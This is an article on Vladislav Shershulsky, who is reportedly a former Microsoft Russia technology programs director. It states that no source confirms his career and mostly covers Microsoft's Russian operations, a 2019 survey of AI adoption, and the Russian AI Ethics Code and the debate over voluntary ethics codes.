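# Vladislav Shershulsky: career at Microsoft Russia and public work on AI ethics

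## Education, scientific background and posts at Microsoft Russia

Vladislav Shershulsky (Владислав Шершульский) is described as a former director of technology programs at Microsoft Russia who went on to public work on AI ethics, but no source yet supports this description. Technology programs are a company's joint work with universities, startups, research centres and public bodies, rather than product sales.

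Searches under the Russian spelling of his surname and the transliterations Shershulsky, Shershulskii and Shershul'skii found no source that names him. His degrees, scientific field, earlier employers and dates at Microsoft are therefore unknown. The Russian wording of his job title is also unknown, and "director of technology programs" could translate several different posts. No scientific paper can be credited to him, because a matching surname would prove little without an institution or field to check it against. A staff biography or interview could well exist under the spelling Shershulskiy or in back issues of the Russian computer press, neither of which has been searched.

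The company's own history in Russia is easier to document, though none of it is evidence of what he did there.

### Microsoft in Russia and its technology programs

Microsoft dates its Russian business to 1992. An undated company profile, written after 2013, mentions a head office in Moscow, activity in 70 cities and more than 10,000 Russian companies among its authorised partners. Customers in Russia got their software licences from an affiliate, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited.

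Microsoft also did some engineering in Russia. In October 2013 it set up a separate legal entity for research and development, Microsoft Development Center Rus, under Dmitry Khalin, Microsoft's technical director in Russia. In a company profile, Microsoft says its Russian specialists developed business software for Russia, Eastern Europe and the wider European market, and gave technical support worldwide for Dynamics NAV, a business management package. It also presents AI as a main line of its work and puts the staff of its AI and Research Group at more than 5,000, without saying whether any of them worked in Russia.

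One program for startups ran through GenerationS, which calls itself the largest startup accelerator in Russia and Eastern Europe. (An accelerator gives young companies training and contacts for a fixed period.) Microsoft joined as a technology partner. According to GenerationS, the startup program offered consulting, training, infrastructure and technical support for developing software, and help with raising money later. Microsoft would also help startups run pilot projects with industrial customers. That may have been the most valuable part for a young firm selling to large companies, because a pilot gives it a first customer to cite. The announcement describes plans, not which startups took part or how they fared. Microsoft's speaker was Anastasia Makeenok, who headed its work on innovative entrepreneurship in Eastern Europe.

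Microsoft also supported a 2019 study of how Russian companies were using AI, by the Russian Association for Electronic Communications (РАЭК), an internet industry body, and the Higher School of Economics (НИУ ВШЭ), a university in Moscow. The study's slides, *Цифровая экономика от теории к практике* ("The digital economy from theory to practice"), list industrial companies, banks, telecoms operators and retailers as the leading users. Industrial companies used AI to automate production and forecast events, banks to score customers and recognise faces, telecoms operators to run chatbots, and retailers for pricing and internal paperwork.

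Specific examples include bots at Tinkoff Bank that handled about 20% of customer queries and a machine-learning system that the bank VTB used against fraud across its channels. In the chemical industry, a system that would recommend settings for the production process was expected to raise productivity by 5%.

Russian AI specialists and experts surveyed for the study most often named better business processes as a potential benefit of AI for business (58%), followed by new products and services (49%) and higher labour productivity (41%). Only 27% named lower costs. These figures reflect the opinions of people who work in the field and do not measure how many companies had adopted AI or improved anything with it. The slides do not give the sample size.

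Russian respondents' answers about risks differed somewhat from the international figures that the slides take from Microsoft and *The Economist*. The Russian respondents worried most about carrying projects through, with 48% naming a shortage of staff or tools for putting AI into use. Internationally, 36% named project risk. High cost was the most common concern internationally, at 42%, while 31% of Russian respondents named cost or financial risks. About a third named security in both sets of figures. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different surveys and the categories do not match exactly.

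Asked about challenges, as distinct from risks, half of the Russian respondents chose data management (collection, analysis and the handling of results), 37% chose the supply and qualifications of specialists, and 27% chose the need to change existing business models. РАЭК/НИУ ВШЭ treat AI throughout as a problem of management and investment. Apart from security, the risks on the slides all fall on the company that buys the system, such as a poor return or employees unwilling to learn new technology. The slides do not list unfair treatment of the people about whom a system makes decisions as a risk, even though they describe customer scoring and face recognition as uses.

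### Job cuts and the end of the Russian business

Microsoft's Russian workforce was shrinking well before the company left the country. According to *Microsoft is downsizing its offices in Russia*, an undated Made in Russia item relaying a report by the business news outlet RBC, the workforce had fallen from about 1,000 employees to 300 since 2014, and a further cut of up to 15% was expected. RBC's industry sources attributed the 2013–2017 reductions to a change of strategy, a revised business model and the move to cloud services. The 2017–2019 reductions mainly affected support departments.

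The percentages in that account are hard to reconcile with the totals, because cuts of 10–15% in the first period and about 15% in the second would leave more than 700 people out of 1,000. Either the first figure was an annual rate or many other people left outside the planned cuts. It is clear enough that staff numbers fell, but the size of the decline rests on unnamed sources.

Shostal (2025), in *Microsoft officially leaves the Russian market*, later reported that the subsidiary Microsoft Rus was preparing to file for bankruptcy in a Moscow court. Gazprombank, a large Russian bank, had sued it for more than 90 million rubles over a technical support agreement made in September 2021, and the court awarded the bank over $900,000. Shostal's source for this was an outlet that was itself citing another.

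No source found gives a date or reason for Shershulsky's departure. He could have left during the cuts, during the withdrawal that followed 2022, or at another time for his own reasons.

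## Public work on AI ethics in Russian expert and industry bodies

No source names Shershulsky as a participant in Russian bodies on AI ethics, either before 2022 or since. His views on what an ethics code can achieve, who is responsible for harm done by an AI system, and when law should replace self-regulation are also unknown. He may still have taken part, because published accounts do not always name every participant.

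The Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration (RANEPA), a state university, issued a series of reports on ethics and digital technology titled *Этика и «цифра»* ("Ethics and the digital"). The 2021 report does not list Shershulsky as an author or in its acknowledgements. An earlier report in the series, on personal data and the development of AI, was presented at the Gaidar Forum in January 2020, according to Webiomed (2020). Its contributor list has not yet been checked.

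He is also missing from the contributors and acknowledgements in Neznamov (2024), *The White Paper on Ethics in AI*, a book of 42 ethical questions with answers, examples and expert comments. None of the listed contributors has a Microsoft affiliation. The acknowledgements seem to include people the book only quotes, since both experts quoted on AI in sport appear there, so he is unlikely to have been quoted or otherwise credited in the book.

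### Who spoke for Microsoft

Microsoft took part in Russian discussions of AI ethics, but none of the speakers identified so far is Shershulsky. On October 29, 2019, Steve Crown, a vice president and deputy general counsel at the parent corporation, lectured in Russia on AI and human rights. The Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank, hosted him. Its *Expert Meeting with Microsoft Vice President Steve Crown* (2019) describes the audience only as leading Russian experts, so Shershulsky could have been among them.

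Ekaterina Lipova, Microsoft Russia's data protection officer, spoke for the company at a conference on December 8, 2020 hosted by MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university in Moscow. According to MGIMO's *AI Global Dimension* (2021), Lipova covered AI ethics and technical standards, the areas of AI that Microsoft thought most promising, and ways to protect personal data when introducing AI.

Elsa Ganeeva, who worked in government relations at Microsoft Russia, appears in two other programmes. The 2021 Russian Internet Governance Forum programme lists her, apparently for the session on AI and ethics, and an undated MGIMO programme gives her topic as a "Responsible AI governance model".

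All three speakers worked in law, data protection or government relations. Microsoft may have treated AI ethics in Russia mainly as a legal and public-policy matter, which would leave less of a public role for someone running technology programs. Four events are too few to be sure, and Shershulsky could have spoken at others or taken up the subject after leaving the company.

Microsoft's responsible AI principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Without a statement of Shershulsky's own to compare with them, there is no way to tell whether he repeated company policy or went beyond it.

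### The Russian AI Ethics Code

The main product of these discussions was the Russian AI Ethics Code, a voluntary set of principles for civilian uses of AI. Neznamov dates its creation to 2019, but Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration, told the MGIMO conference in December 2020 that work on it was only beginning. She said that the president had ordered the work and that it would rely on the professional community. Her account is more likely, since she was speaking at the time and the first signing took place on October 26, 2021.

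No source was found showing that Shershulsky or Microsoft helped draft the Code, or that Microsoft signed it. Lipova's talk at the conference where Zakharova announced the work is not evidence that Microsoft took part in it.

Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, who is responsible for putting the Code's principles into practice. These officers can stand for election to a commission that oversees the Code, or join one of its six working groups. Three of the groups deal with medicine, education and justice. The others assess the risks and humanitarian impact of AI systems, collect good practice, and examine how well signatories carry out the Code.

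The commission is based at the AI Alliance, the Russian industry association of companies that develop and use AI. Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, edited the White Paper and chaired the commission when it was published. The scientific editor came from Yandex, the Russian search and technology company. Large Russian companies thus had a leading part in explaining the Code as well as applying it.

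The White Paper counts 850 Russian signatories to the Code and 42 from other countries. *From Principles to Practice* (2025), a Global Digital Forum article promoting a further signing ceremony that June, puts the total at more than 900, including more than 50 international companies. By then the commission and its groups had also produced guidelines on digital replicas of people, recommender systems and autonomous transport, and a separate code for healthcare. The number of signatures shows the Code's reach but is little evidence of whether signatories changed how they build or use AI.

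### Disagreement over ethics codes

Some Russian specialists doubted the value of such codes before this one opened for signature. At a Moscow webinar on the ethics of big data on March 31, 2021, Ivan Begtin, director of the non-profit organisation Information Culture, listed re-identification of people from indirect data, loss of privacy and new forms of discrimination among the public's concerns. He argued that codes of ethics would not solve these problems and that businesses put forward ethics initiatives to soften future state regulation. He said the public already wanted regulation, and the main obstacle was the limited training of the people who write the rules.

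Vera Adaeva of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a state-backed development body, agreed that codes would not be enough. She added that technology's regulators and developers belong to separate communities, so the regulators lack technical knowledge. The Institute of Information Society's account of the webinar, *IIS leading experts participated in the discussion of big data ethics* (2021), does not mention Shershulsky or Microsoft.

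Other speakers saw more use for voluntary rules. Yaroslav Eferin, a World Bank consultant, suggested that each company set rules of conduct for its own services, and that the state recommend this rather than prescribe specific ethical norms. Yuri Hohlov, who chaired the panel, thought that developers could build some principles into algorithms as fixed restrictions, so that people would not have to make a long series of routine ethical choices. Neznamov, then working on AI regulation at Sberbank, wanted rules that protected citizens' rights without unreasonably hindering developers.

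Eferin's proposal does not really answer Begtin's point. If companies write their own rules to prevent regulation, asking more companies to write rules does not solve the problem. Hohlov's restrictions would be harder to ignore than a written promise, but someone would still have to choose them and check that they worked.

At the MGIMO conference, Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which Russia then belonged, had said that because ethical standards are not binding, courts do not use them to protect people, and they offer no legal protection in dealings with business. For that reason, the Council had set up a committee to consider a legal instrument. Clara Neppel of the IEEE, an international engineering association, described an intermediate option at the same event. Since 2018 the IEEE had run a certification program with audit criteria for transparency,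 accountability and algorithmic bias. An audit gives outsiders something to check, but it does not by itself give an injured person a claim in court.

The journal article *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* uses Russia as its example of the weakness that Begtin and Kleijssen described. It criticizes Russia for relying largely on unenforceable ethical principles and leaving industry to apply them. The Code's ethics officers and working groups give signatories a way to discuss difficult cases and learn from one another. But they are a weaker safeguard for someone harmed by an AI system, because the Code is only a recommendation and the officer responsible for compliance works for the company concerned.
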